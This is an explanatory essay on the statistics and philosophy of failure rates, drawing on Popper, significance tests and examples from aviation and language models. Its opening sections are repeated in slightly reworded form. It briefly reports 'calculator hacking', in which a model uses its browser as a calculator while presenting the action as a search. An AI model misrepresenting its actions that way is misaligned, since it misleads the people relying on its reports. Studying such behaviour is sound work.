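# Why one observed failure does not refute a claimed low failure rate

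## What a claimed failure rate says

A failure rate is the probability that a system fails on a single occasion of use. Engineers state such rates for aircraft controls, driverless cars and, more recently, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The stated rate is usually very small, but someone eventually sees the system fail, and people often take that failure as proof that the rate was wrong. Whether they are right depends first on what the rate meant.

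Take two claims about the same system. "It never fails" is a universal claim: it covers every use, past and future, without exception. If the system fails once, the claim is false, and no later run of good results can repair it. "It fails less than once per million uses" is a failure-rate claim, which puts the probability of failure on each use below one in a million. A probability can be that low and still be above zero, so a failure can happen on any use, the first one included, while the claim remains true. (The philosopher Karl Popper made the point general: no finite record of results logically contradicts a claim of this kind.)

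Engineers have good reason not to claim that a complicated machine will never fail. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied how to judge driverless cars from road tests. They set a lower limit on the probability of a fatal accident per mile, for example one in a million billion, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a highway even if the car's software is perfect.

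### Trials, failures and rates

A trial is one occasion on which the system could fail, such as a query, a flight or a mile. A failure rate means very little without its unit, because the choice of unit changes the number a great deal. Suppose a chatbot fails on one message in a million, and a user sends it ten messages a day. Over a year, that user sends 3,650 messages and has about a 0.36% chance, or one in 275, of seeing at least one failure.

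Aviation expresses failure rates per flight hour. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines an average probability per flight hour in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aeroplanes. The manufacturer predicts how many times a given failure will occur over the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, then divides by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly.

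A failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The FAA counts any occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, whether it stops working or does the wrong thing. Zhao and colleagues use the word for whichever event interests the assessor, a crash in one calculation and a death in another. The choice is harder with language models. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave several models the same prompts many times and counted as a failure every response that the judge did not label safe and coherent, so the total included both gibberish and harmful instructions. Counting only the harmful responses would give a lower rate.

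With the trial and the failure fixed, the rate is the probability of failure per trial, usually written p.

### Exact rates, upper bounds and counts

People use the phrase "failure rate" for three different statements, and a single failure bears on each of them differently.

An exact-rate claim gives p a value. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made such claims about OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by replaying old conversations with a newer model and counting misbehaviour in the new responses. One behaviour was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4. The rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Showing that the forecast was badly wrong required a measured frequency. One case of calculator hacking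 would not have been enough, since the forecast itself implied that there would be some.

An upper-bound claim only sets a maximum for p. The FAA asks that any failure condition capable of killing several people have a probability "on the order of" one in a billion per flight hour or less, and it accepts figures up to three times higher as being of that order. Williams and colleagues also tested an upper bound, preregistering the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of roughly 3 cases per 100,000 or more. Their audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kind, but a single instance would not have refuted the hypothesis, because it was about the rate. An upper bound also holds for systems that fail far less often than it allows, so "less than once per million uses" is true even of a system that never fails.

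A count records k failures in the n trials so far. As *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) points out, k/n is only an estimate of the failure rate p, and anyone who quotes it should quote a level of confidence with it. The count and the rate are easy to confuse because k/n looks like p.

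## What a claimed failure rate says

A failure rate is the probability that a system fails on a single occasion of use. Engineers state such rates for aircraft controls, driverless cars and, more recently, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The stated rate is usually very small, but eventually someone sees the system fail. Whether that failure proves the rate wrong, as people often assume, depends first on what the rate meant.

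Take two claims about the same system. "It never fails" is a universal claim: it covers every use, past and future, without exception. If the system fails once, the claim is false, and no later run of good results can repair it. "It fails less than once per million uses" is a failure-rate claim, which puts the probability of failure on each use below one in a million. A probability can be that low and still be above zero, so a failure can happen on any use, the first one included, while the claim remains true. (The philosopher Karl Popper made the point general: no finite record of results logically contradicts a claim of this kind.)

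Engineers have good reason not to claim that a complicated machine will never fail. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied how to judge driverless cars from road tests. They set a lower bound on the probability of a fatal accident per mile, for example one in a million billion, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a highway even if the car's software is perfect.

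### Trials, failures and rates

A trial is one occasion on which the system could fail, such as a query, a flight or a mile. A failure rate quoted without this unit means very little, because the choice of unit changes the number a great deal. Suppose a chatbot fails on one message in a million, and somebody sends it ten messages a day. Over a year's 3,650 messages, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.36%, or one in 275. The same chatbot can therefore be described as having a failure rate of one in a million per message or one in 275 per user per year.

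Aviation expresses failure rates per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, defines an average probability per flight hour. The manufacturer predicts how many times a given failure will occur over the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, then divides by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly.

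A failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, whether it stops working or does the wrong thing. Zhao and colleagues use the word for whichever event interests the assessor, a crash in one calculation and a death in another. The choice is harder for language models. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several models the same prompts many times and counted as a failure every response that the judge did not label safe and coherent. The total therefore included both gibberish and harmful instructions. Counting only the harmful responses would give a lower rate from the same data.

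With the trial and the failure fixed, the rate is the probability of failure per trial, usually written p.

### Exact rates, upper bounds and counts

People use the phrase "failure rate" for three different statements, and a single failure bears on each of them differently.

An exact-rate claim gives p a value. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made such claims about OpenAI's models by replaying old conversations with a newer model and counting misbehaviour in the new responses. One behaviour was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses. The rate in real use was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast. This measured rate showed that the forecast was badly wrong. A single case of calculator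 hacking would not have shown that, because the forecast implied that some cases would occur.

An upper-bound claim only sets a maximum for p. The FAA asks that any failure condition capable of killing several people have a probability "on the order of" one in a billion per flight hour or less, and it may accept a figure up to three times higher as still being of that order. Williams and colleagues also tested an upper bound, registering in advance the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above roughly 3 cases per 100,000. Their audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kind, but a single instance would not have refuted the hypothesis, because it was about how often such behaviour occurs. An upper bound is also true of any system that fails much less often than the bound allows, so "less than once per million uses" is true of a system that never fails.

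A count is a record of k failures in n trials so far. Dividing k by n gives only an estimate of the failure rate p, as *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) points out, and anyone who quotes that estimate should quote a level of confidence with it. Without one, the estimate is easy to mistake for p itself.

The difference between a failure count and a failure rate is clearest when the count is zero, because a system with no observed failures can still have a failure rate above zero. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models on school mathematics problems with an evaluation size of a million, reports zero failures as a range of 0 to 5.3 failures per million. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) instead recommends adding one to the failures and two to the trials before dividing, so zero failures in 1,000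 trials gives an estimate of about one in 1,000. This estimate is cautious, and is about a thousand times too high for a system that actually fails once in a million trials.

The phrase "less than once in every million uses" is meant as a probability, but the everyday wording adds to the confusion because it can be read as a count. Read that way, it means no failures in any million uses, since the only whole number below one is zero, and a single failure would refute it. A claim about probability doesn't guarantee that every batch of a million will be free of failures, and the arithmetic shows how much stronger such a guarantee would be.

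### The chance of at least one failure

The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example of a program that fails on 10% of its runs. If a tester runs it five times, the probability that all five runs succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 41%. The tester needs 44 runs to raise that chance above 99%.

For n independent trials, each with failure probability p, the same reasoning gives

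P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The average number of failures to expect is np. When p is small and n is large, there is a convenient approximation, the Poisson distribution, which needs only that one number:

P(exactly k failures) ≈ e^(−np) × (np)^k / k!

Setting k to zero gives e^(−np) for a clean record, so the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − e^(−np). The results for a rate of exactly one in a million are these:

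| Trials | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

In the row for a million trials, a system that averages one failure per million uses has a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. Two failures in the first million uses would therefore not be strange.

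Over a billion trials, the number of failures is much more predictable. It will fall between about 940 and 1,060 95% of the time, and it would be astonishing to see none.

### When a true claim predicts failures

Language model use now falls at the bottom of that table. The United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day. If ChatGPT failed in some specified way on exactly one message in a million, that traffic would produce about 2,500 failures a day, or one about every 35 seconds, and more than 900,000 a year. A user who posts a picture of one such failure has therefore found something that the one-in-a-million rate predicts. The number of users has grown since then, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported in July 2026 that it had reached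 one billion.

The same arithmetic applies to much smaller rates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if a billion people run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. If each person's agent did just one task a day, the expected number of failures would be one a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes low-probability events under such use as "eventual certainties". The probability of at least one such event never reaches 100%, but the difference soon stops mattering. The statistician David Hand calls the general principle the law of truly large numbers. Scientific American illustrated it with lotteries, where a strange coincidence that is very unlikely to happen to any particular player is very likely to happen to somebody.

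A reported failure may be just what we should expect if the claim is true. This is clearest when the claim gives an exact rate. An upper bound allows failures but doesn't require them. "At most one in a million" implies an average of at most about 1,000 failures in a billion uses, but a system with a far lower rate might produce three, or none. In both cases, the report is hard to interpret without knowing the number of trials. If the rate were one in a million, the chance of a failure in the first 1,000 uses would be about one in a thousand, so a failure that early would start to make the claim look doubtful. How doubtful depends on the threshold one sets for rejecting it.

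A system can pass its tests and then fail in public even if nobody misjudged its failure rate, because it handles far more queries in deployment than in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. OpenAI warns in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that even a run of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. By the formula, the run would have about a 9.5% chance of catching it.

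Aviation regulators define categories of failure partly by how often they expect them to occur. The FAA tolerates failures that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people if they are "extremely remote", with a probability of roughly one in ten million per flight hour or less. It says such a failure may occur a few times during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. If a type flew 50 million hours in total and the rate was exactly one in ten million, the expected number of failures would be five. At one in a billion, the expected number would be 0.05, with about a 5% chance of seeing even one, and the FAA accordingly describes failures in that category as not anticipated to occur at all.

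### What the formulas assume

The formula for at least one failure assumes that trials are independent, that p stays constant, and that everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. But one fault can spoil many trials, the rate can change when the system or its conditions of use change, and two observers can classify the same event differently. Most researchers who use the model acknowledge such limits. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation, since responses from the same service may share temporary faults, and Zhao and colleagues say that their assumptions of independence and a constant rate may not hold for cars on the road.

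Some of the arithmetic still holds if p differs from one query to the next. The expected number of failures is then the sum of the individual probabilities. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure by multiplying together each query's chance of success and subtracting the product from one. The Poisson approximation also holds if the trials are independent and every individual probability is small.

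Dependence between failures matters more, although it doesn't change the expected number. Suppose a service fails on one message in a million on average, but each fault ruins 100 messages in a row. A billion messages still produce about 1,000 failures, but these come from only about ten faults. The chance of seeing any failure in a given million messages is therefore about 1%, compared with 63% if failures were independent.

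## Why no finite record contradicts a failure rate

Popper set out the argument about probability claims in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1935 and in English in 1959). He held that a statement is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Universal claims easily meet this condition, but probability claims, including failure rates, don't seem to, and Popper spent several sections of the book on this problem.

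### One counterexample against a universal claim

If all swans are white, the next swan anyone sees will be white. If the next swan is black, the claim that all swans are white is false, and nobody has to judge how much evidence is enough. Logicians call this step modus tollens: if t implies p, and p is false, then t is false.

A thousand white swans don't prove that all swans are white, because the next one may be black. Popper compared natural laws to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", and one working machine would refute it. One sighting proves an existential statement such as "there is a black swan", but no amount of fruitless searching refutes it, since nobody can search everywhere. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) gives an example from computing, "this program will not halt". The claim is false if the program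 stops, but running the program for any length of time can't prove the claim, because it may still stop later.

Sellers of AI systems have made universal claims too. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study by Magesh and colleagues, quotes an advertisement in which the legal publisher LexisNexis said its AI research tool delivers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination is something that a model has made up, so one invented citation among the linked ones would refute the claim. Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal tools produced hallucinations more than 17% of the time, according to the summary in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). But the advertisement covers only linked citations, so a false sentence elsewhere in an answer wouldn't contradict it.

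Successes can prove a universal claim if it covers a limited number of cases and someone checks them all. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out this exception for functions with a finite set of inputs. The exception is little help with chatbots. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten pieces, and because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, a prompt that worked once may fail the next time. The claim "no failures in the first million uses" is easier to check, because a million successes would prove it.

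A refutation also needs a genuine counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper accepted that a single conflicting observation is never enough in practice, because the observer may be biased or the measurement wrong. He compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which follows an agreed procedure and which a court can later overturn. A picture of a chatbot's mistake may be forged or show an older version of the program. But if the mistake is real, it refutes the claim that the chatbot never fails.

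### Improbable results and impossible ones

To refute "this system fails on one use in a million" in the same way, one would need an observation that the claim rules out. In section 65 of his book, Popper argued that there isn't one. Suppose that the failure probability p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that the trials are independent. A particular series of n trials with k failures then has the probability

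p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Both factors are positive, so their product is positive for any n and k. At a failure rate of one in a million, the probability of ten failures in the first ten trials is 10^−60. Nobody would attribute that record to chance, but it is still possible if the claim is true.

Popper's own example was a coin that lands heads every time. He assumed we would stop believing the coin was fair, but the run would not contradict its fairness, because a fair coin tossed long enough will produce long runs of heads. A run of twenty takes about two million tosses on average. If a chatbot fails on one message in a million, independently each time, somebody should get two failures on consecutive messages about once in every trillion messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic of 2.5 billion messages a day, that would happen about every 400 days. The user who got both failures would find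 the one-in-a-million rate very hard to believe, even though it was correct.

A run of failures can be extremely unlikely at a claimed failure rate without contradicting it. Suppose the chatbot fails ten times in 1,000 messages. If its failure rate is one in a million, the chance of this is about 3 in 10^37, so it should practically never happen. But it is still possible, and so is another ten failures in the next 1,000 messages, so even the two runs together don't contradict the claim.

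Popper anticipated this reply. Together, the two bad stretches make one stretch of 2,000 messages with ten failures in each half. Its probability is far smaller, about 7 in 10^74, but it isn't zero, so a long enough series would probably contain such a stretch. However often the bad stretches recur, a defender of the claim can treat them all as one rare event in a longer series.

Popper concluded that only an infinite series could contradict a probability claim, and nobody can observe one. He treated probability as a relative frequency, the share of failures in an endless series of trials, so a series of only failures would have the wrong frequency. Others treat probability as a propensity, a tendency of the physical set-up to produce failures. On that view, even an endless run of failures may be possible, with a probability of zero or infinitely close to zero.

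A finite record can't prove a rate either. Even a million uses without a failure don't establish that the rate is at most one in a million. The chance of such a record is 37% if the rate is exactly one in a million, 14% if it is two in a million, and about one in 22,000 if it is ten in a million. The higher the rate, the stronger the evidence against it, but the record rules out none of these rates. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* makes the general point that in ordinary statistical problems, every statement about the observed data is logically consistent with every statement about the probabilities.

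### What an exact rate implies

In section 66, Popper argued that probabilities still have a logical connection with observations, because an exact rate between 0 and 1 implies existential statements. If exactly one use in a million fails, then the endless series of uses contains at least one failure and at least one success. There will also be another failure after any given use, however late in the series.

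A user who reports a failure has therefore confirmed that failures sometimes occur, which the claim implies. This is weak support for the claim, because every other rate above zero implies the same thing. A chatbot that failed on every second message would also have given the user a failure to report, and much sooner.

Popper's consequence also sets no deadline for the failure. Ten million uses without a failure would refute a prediction that one will occur within those uses, but a rate of one in a million doesn't imply that prediction. It only makes it 99.995% probable. However long a record without failures is, the first failure may still be to come, so the record doesn't contradict an exact rate. The consequence holds only for an endless series, and people retire real systems after a finite number of uses, so a system with a failure rate of one in a million may never fail.

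Popper required each series to have just one probability of failure, so exact rates of "one in a million" and "one in a thousand" contradict each other if claimed for the same system under the same conditions. Any finite record is still logically compatible with either rate.

An upper bound has no such consequence, since it allows a rate of zero, so a failure verifies nothing in the claim.

The possibility of a zero rate can make a large difference in practice. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an account of how regulators certify aircraft software. Test flights are too few to establish the required reliability directly, so the regulators rely partly on confidence that the software is free of faults that could cause a serious failure. Let c be the probability that the software is fault-free, and let q be the probability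 that it fails on a given flight if it does have a fault. Then

P(failure on the next flight) = (1 − c) × q

P(no failure in n flights) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)^n

Suppose c is 99% and q is one in 10,000. The probability of failure on the next flight is then one in a million. Over 62 million flights, roughly the Airbus A320 family's total by 2014, the chance of no failures is still 99%, because fault-free software never fails. If the software instead had a failure rate of exactly one in a million, the probability of failure on the next flight would be the same, but the chance of no failures in 62 million flights would be about 1 in 10^27.

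### What one failure does refute

In the aircraft example, a single failure would refute the low figure, but only because of the extra assumption that software with a fault fails once in 10,000 flights. The failure would show that the software has a fault, so its failure rate would be one in 10,000, a hundred times the probability the regulators started with.

Without such an assumption, logic excludes much less. If a record contains at least one failure and at least one success, the expression p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) is zero when p is 0 or 1 and above zero for every value in between. The failure therefore rules out a rate of exactly zero, but not a rate of one in a billion, one in a million or one in ten.

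Ruling out a failure rate of zero can still greatly reduce confidence in future performance. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered an assessor who is 90% sure that some software is fault-free and has only rough beliefs about its failure rate if it is not. They calculated the lowest probability, consistent with those beliefs, that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. As successes accumulate without a failure, this worst-case probability approaches 100%. In one of their examples, it cannot exceed 90.5% after a failure, however many successes are observed. The limit is the same after ten failures as after one, because the first failure already rules out fault-free software. In another example, where the assessor's other beliefs allow higher failure rates,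 the limit is about one in 22,000.

"This system cannot fail in this way" is also a universal claim, although a narrower one. Suppose a developer argues that a customer-service chatbot can't reveal one customer's address to another because it only ever has access to one customer's records at a time. One leaked address refutes that conclusion but doesn't identify the mistake in the argument. As Popper observed, a false prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. The chatbot may have had access to both sets of records, or an employee may have entered the address in the wrong account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts his example of Uranus, which strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws seemed to predict. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846.

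Refuting the claim that a failure cannot happen may also undermine a claimed failure rate without contradicting it. If the developer's only reason for claiming a leak rate below one in a million was that leaks were impossible, a leak removes that reason, but the rate could still be below one in a million.

### How probability could explain anything

No finite number of observed failures can contradict a false failure rate, for the same reason that one failure can't contradict a true one. This was a problem for Popper, who held that scientific statements must be refutable. By that standard, probability claims would seem to have no scientific content, yet physicists were using them with great success, for instance to explain the pressure of a gas by the collisions of its molecules. Popper admitted that this had to look like a fatal blow to his whole account of science.

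In section 67 he used the law of gravity to show what could go wrong if people used probability claims without restraint. Suppose that particles really move at random. There is then a minute but nonzero probability, q, that all the particles in a region will happen to move just as the law of gravity requires during a certain period. If the periods are independent, about 4.6/q of them are enough to give a 99% chance that this happens at least once. For a q of 10^−100, that means 4.6 × 10^100 periods, which is a huge but finite number. If the world lasts that long, gravity can be "explained" as an accident that was almost bound to happen at some time and is happening now.

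Popper dismissed such speculation as metaphysics because the same reasoning would "explain" any other regularity, including one that contradicted the law of gravity. He had assumed that everyone would see it was useless, but in a later footnote he conceded that it was more tempting than he had imagined. He cited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had argued in 1928 that a world that had run down would almost certainly wind itself up again by accident, given enough time.

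A company could defend its failure rate in the same way. Suppose its chatbot fails on half of all messages, but the company insists that the true rate is one in a million and that its customers have been unlucky. No finite record would prove the company wrong by logic alone. Popper's solution was to adopt a rule that treats extremely improbable results as if the claim had prohibited them. Statistical tests also go beyond strict falsification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) points out that they reject a hypothesis because it makes the observed data too improbable, not because it makes them impossible.

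## Rules for rejecting a probability claim, and their critics

In section 68 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper proposed that scientists should never explain "reproducible regularities" as "accumulations of accidents". This is a rule for rejecting probability claims, which scientists choose to adopt and can't prove correct. Mathematicians had suggested such rules long before Popper, and statisticians have suggested others since. The rules differ on whether a single failure can ever be enough to reject a claim.

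### Popper's rule

Popper accepted that improbable things happen. For example, all the molecules in a small volume of gas might briefly gather in one part of it. But a physicist who saw this couldn't make it happen again, and so could never find out whether it was real or a mistake in the observation. Popper therefore didn't count it as a physical effect. He would regard a probability claim as falsified only if physicists could reproduce the deviation from it. His rule allows odd runs of results, even many of them, but excludes deviations that people can predict and reproduce, such as an excess always in the same direction.

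Under this rule, one failure can't falsify a claimed rate of one in a million. Two failures on consecutive messages can't either if the user sends another thousand messages and sees no more, because the event isn't reproducible. If each further thousand messages brings a few more failures, the excess is reproducible and the claim is false by Popper's standard.

Testers can refute a claimed failure rate only if the excess over that rate recurs, which is easy to confuse with one particular failure recurring. Suppose a chatbot gets a certain question wrong every time anyone asks it. This reproducible effect refutes any claim that the chatbot rarely fails on that question. But if only one message in ten million contains the question, the chatbot may still fail on fewer than one message in a million overall. To falsify the overall rate, testers would need to find too many failures among ordinary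 messages, and then again in a new sample.

Popper saw that his rule required a cut-off below which a probability counts as negligible, and that any particular number would be arbitrary. He replied that physicists work with so many events that the exact cut-off hardly matters. The same is true of failures in very large samples. At a rate of one in a million, a billion uses should produce about 1,000 failures. The claim would be rejected at about 1,100 failures if the cut-off is a probability of one in a thousand, and at about 1,150 if it is one in a million. With only a million uses, however, the same change of cut-off raises the number of failures needed to reject the claim from six to ten.

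So the reply is weakest when there are few failures, which is usually the case when somebody reports one. Popper based his argument on gas pressure, where the number of molecules is enormous, and at first he thought other cases would reduce to this one without much difficulty. In a later note he was less sure and said they needed "very subtle statistical methods".

In later notes, Popper also explained why he still thought probability claims could be tested severely. If a coin is fair, the share of heads in a million tosses has a 99.3% chance of lying within 0.00135 of one half. That interval covers only 0.27% of the range from no heads to all heads, so the hypothesis predicts a narrow range of results with near certainty, and almost any share outside it would count strongly against the hypothesis. Popper suggested that scientists could decide to treat a strongly unfavourable result in a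 large sample as a falsification. In 1972 he added that the philosopher Donald Gillies had found "a new solution" in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements*, a paper published the year before.

### Cournot's principle

The oldest rejection rule is Cournot's principle, which holds that an event of very small probability singled out in advance will not happen. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli, who argued in 1713 that people can treat a very high probability as "moral certainty". In 1843, the French mathematician Augustin Cournot gave the example of a heavy cone balanced on its tip, which is mathematically possible but so improbable that he called it physically impossible.

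Some mathematicians saw this as much more than a rule of thumb. Paul Lévy argued in the 1920s that it was the only way to connect probability theory with the world, because a theory that excludes nothing has no practical meaning. *Statistical tests* (2016) recounts a related idea from the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who tried to define what probability statements mean by giving rules for rejecting them.

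Maurice Fréchet, who named the principle in 1949, distinguished two forms of it:

- In its strong form, an improbable event named before a single trial will not happen on that trial.
- In its weak form, improbable events happen only rarely over many trials.

Under the strong form, one failure can refute a claimed failure rate. Émile Borel, who accepted this form, suggested that people could neglect a probability of one in a million "at the human scale". Suppose a user predicts that a chatbot will fail on the next message, and it does. If the claimed rate was one in a million, Borel would have ruled out that failure, so anyone who applies his threshold must reject the claim. The principle doesn't cover a failure that someone picks out afterwards from a billion messages.

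But many people can name events in advance. If every ChatGPT user in mid-2025 had announced before each message that it would fail, a true failure rate of one in a million would have produced about 2,500 correct announcements a day, each of which would have wrongly counted as a refutation. Andrei Kolmogorov, who also held the strong form, thought it reasonable to apply what usually happens to a particular case only if there was some reason to think the case had no special features, and a failure that became public because it was a failure plainly has a special feature.

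The weak form avoids these false refutations because it allows for the 2,500 failures, but it cannot be used to judge any particular record. As Shafer explains, it supports only the conclusion that an observed frequency is *usually* close to the probability. To conclude that the frequency is close in a particular case, one must assume that the usual thing happened, and justifying that assumption requires the strong form.

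### Fisher's tests and Gillies's rule

British statisticians took little notice of Cournot's principle and developed significance tests as a separate subject. In the best-known form, due to R. A. Fisher, the tester calculates how probable a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be if the hypothesis were true. If this probability is below a chosen level, often 5%, the tester concludes that either something rare has happened or the hypothesis is false.

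Fisher didn't think one such result settled the matter. He wrote in 1935 that a one-in-a-million chance will certainly occur, at its proper frequency, however surprised we may be when it happens to us. To show that an effect is real, he wanted an experiment that would rarely fail to give a significant result. This is close to Popper's demand for reproducibility.

A rejection rule must also specify which improbable results count against the claim. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the probability of exactly 500,000 heads is only 0.08%, yet no result fits a fair coin better. The problem is worse with a complete record of the tosses, because every possible series of a thousand tosses of a fair coin is equally and extremely improbable. Popper concluded that a full record is useless for testing a probability claim, and that the tester must extract a summary from it, such as the number of heads.

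Gillies dealt with the coin by comparing the probability of a result with that of the most probable result. In outline, his rule works like this. The tester uses the hypothesis to work out the probability f(x) of each value x of some summary X, such as the number of failures. Let f_max be the probability of the most probable value. The tester then looks for a set of values C, the rejection region, that meets two conditions:

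P(X is in C) ≤ k₀

f(x) / f_max ≤ l₀ for every x in C

Here k₀ and l₀ are small numbers fixed by convention. If the observed value is in C, the tester treats the hypothesis as falsified. Exactly 500,000 heads can never be in C, because it is the most probable value and its ratio is therefore 1. A single throw of a die can't falsify the hypothesis that the die is fair, because all six results are equally probable and so no region meets the second condition.

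If the claimed failure rate is one in a million, the rule gives very different results for one failure in a million uses and one failure in 10,000 uses, because the expected number of failures is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

| Failures | Probability, 1 expected | Ratio to most probable | Probability, 0.01 expected | Ratio to most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.990 | 1 |
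| 1 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.17 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.04 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |

In a million uses, one failure is as probable as none, so it can't count against the claim. If k₀ and l₀ are both 5%, rejecting the claim takes four failures. In 10,000 uses, one failure is a hundred times less probable than none, and the chance of one or more is about 1%, so one failure is enough to reject the claim.

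One failure can even be too few for a claimed exact rate. At a rate of exactly one in a million, ten million uses would produce about ten failures on average, and the probability of seeing only one is about 0.05%. Too few failures cannot refute an upper bound such as "at most one in a million". To test that bound, it is enough to check whether there are too many failures for a rate of exactly one in a million, because that number would also be too many for any lower rate.

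### Neyman's paradox

The statistician Jerzy Neyman found a more serious problem than the arbitrary cut-off. Even after people agree on a significance level of 5%, many different rejection regions have a probability of 5%, and they can give conflicting results. Redhead (1974), in *On Neyman's Paradox and the Theory of Statistical Tests*, used this problem to argue against Gillies. In its strongest form, whatever the sample, the hypothesis is rejected under one convention but not under another.

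A single failure is enough to produce the conflict. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a part fails at random at a constant rate of one failure per million hours. One engineer records the time until the first failure. Another records the reciprocal of that time, in failures per million hours. They have the same information, and both decide to reject the claim if their number falls in the least probable 5% of values. Since both quantities are continuous, the least probable values are those with the lowest probability density, or probability per unit of the scale.

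On the time scale, the density is highest at zero and falls steadily, so long waits are the least probable values. The first engineer therefore rejects the claim if the part lasts more than about 3 million hours. On the second engineer's scale, a failure between 5,000 and 10,000 hours becomes a rate between 100 and 200 per million hours. Early failures are spread over a huge range of high rates, so their density is low. The second engineer rejects the claim if the part fails before about 51,000 hours or lasts beyond about 10.7 million.

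| First failure at | Engineer who records the time | Engineer who records the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | keeps the claim | rejects the claim |
| 1 million hours | keeps the claim | keeps the claim |
| 5 million hours | rejects the claim | keeps the claim |

Each engineer has a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim, so the significance level gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Gillies's rule doesn't settle the dispute when the quantity is continuous, because the ratio f(x)/f_max changes with the scale too.

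Max Albert replies that nobody observes a continuous quantity. Instruments record a limited number of digits, and relabeling a recorded value doesn't change its probability. If both engineers start from a time rounded to the nearest hour, they will agree on which values are least probable. Konstantin Genin, in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, doesn't adopt this solution, because scientists commonly state their problems in continuous terms. Rounding also leaves part of the difficulty, since an engineer who rounds the rate instead of the time will group the early failures differently.

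### Stating the alternatives

Neyman and Egon Pearson's own answer was to specify what else might be true. Among the regions with the agreed significance level, the tester should choose the one with the highest probability of containing the result if the hypothesis is false. Statisticians call that probability the power of the test.

Suppose the engineers worry that the part fails 100 times as often as the manufacturer claims. It would then have a 99.4% chance of failing before 51,000 hours and practically no chance of lasting 3 million, so they should reject the claim if the part fails early. It no longer matters which number the engineers write down, because changing the scale multiplies the densities under both hypotheses by the same factor. If they suspect instead that the part fails only a tenth as often as claimed, they should reject the claim if the part lasts a long time, because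 a part that good would have a 74% chance of lasting 3 million hours.

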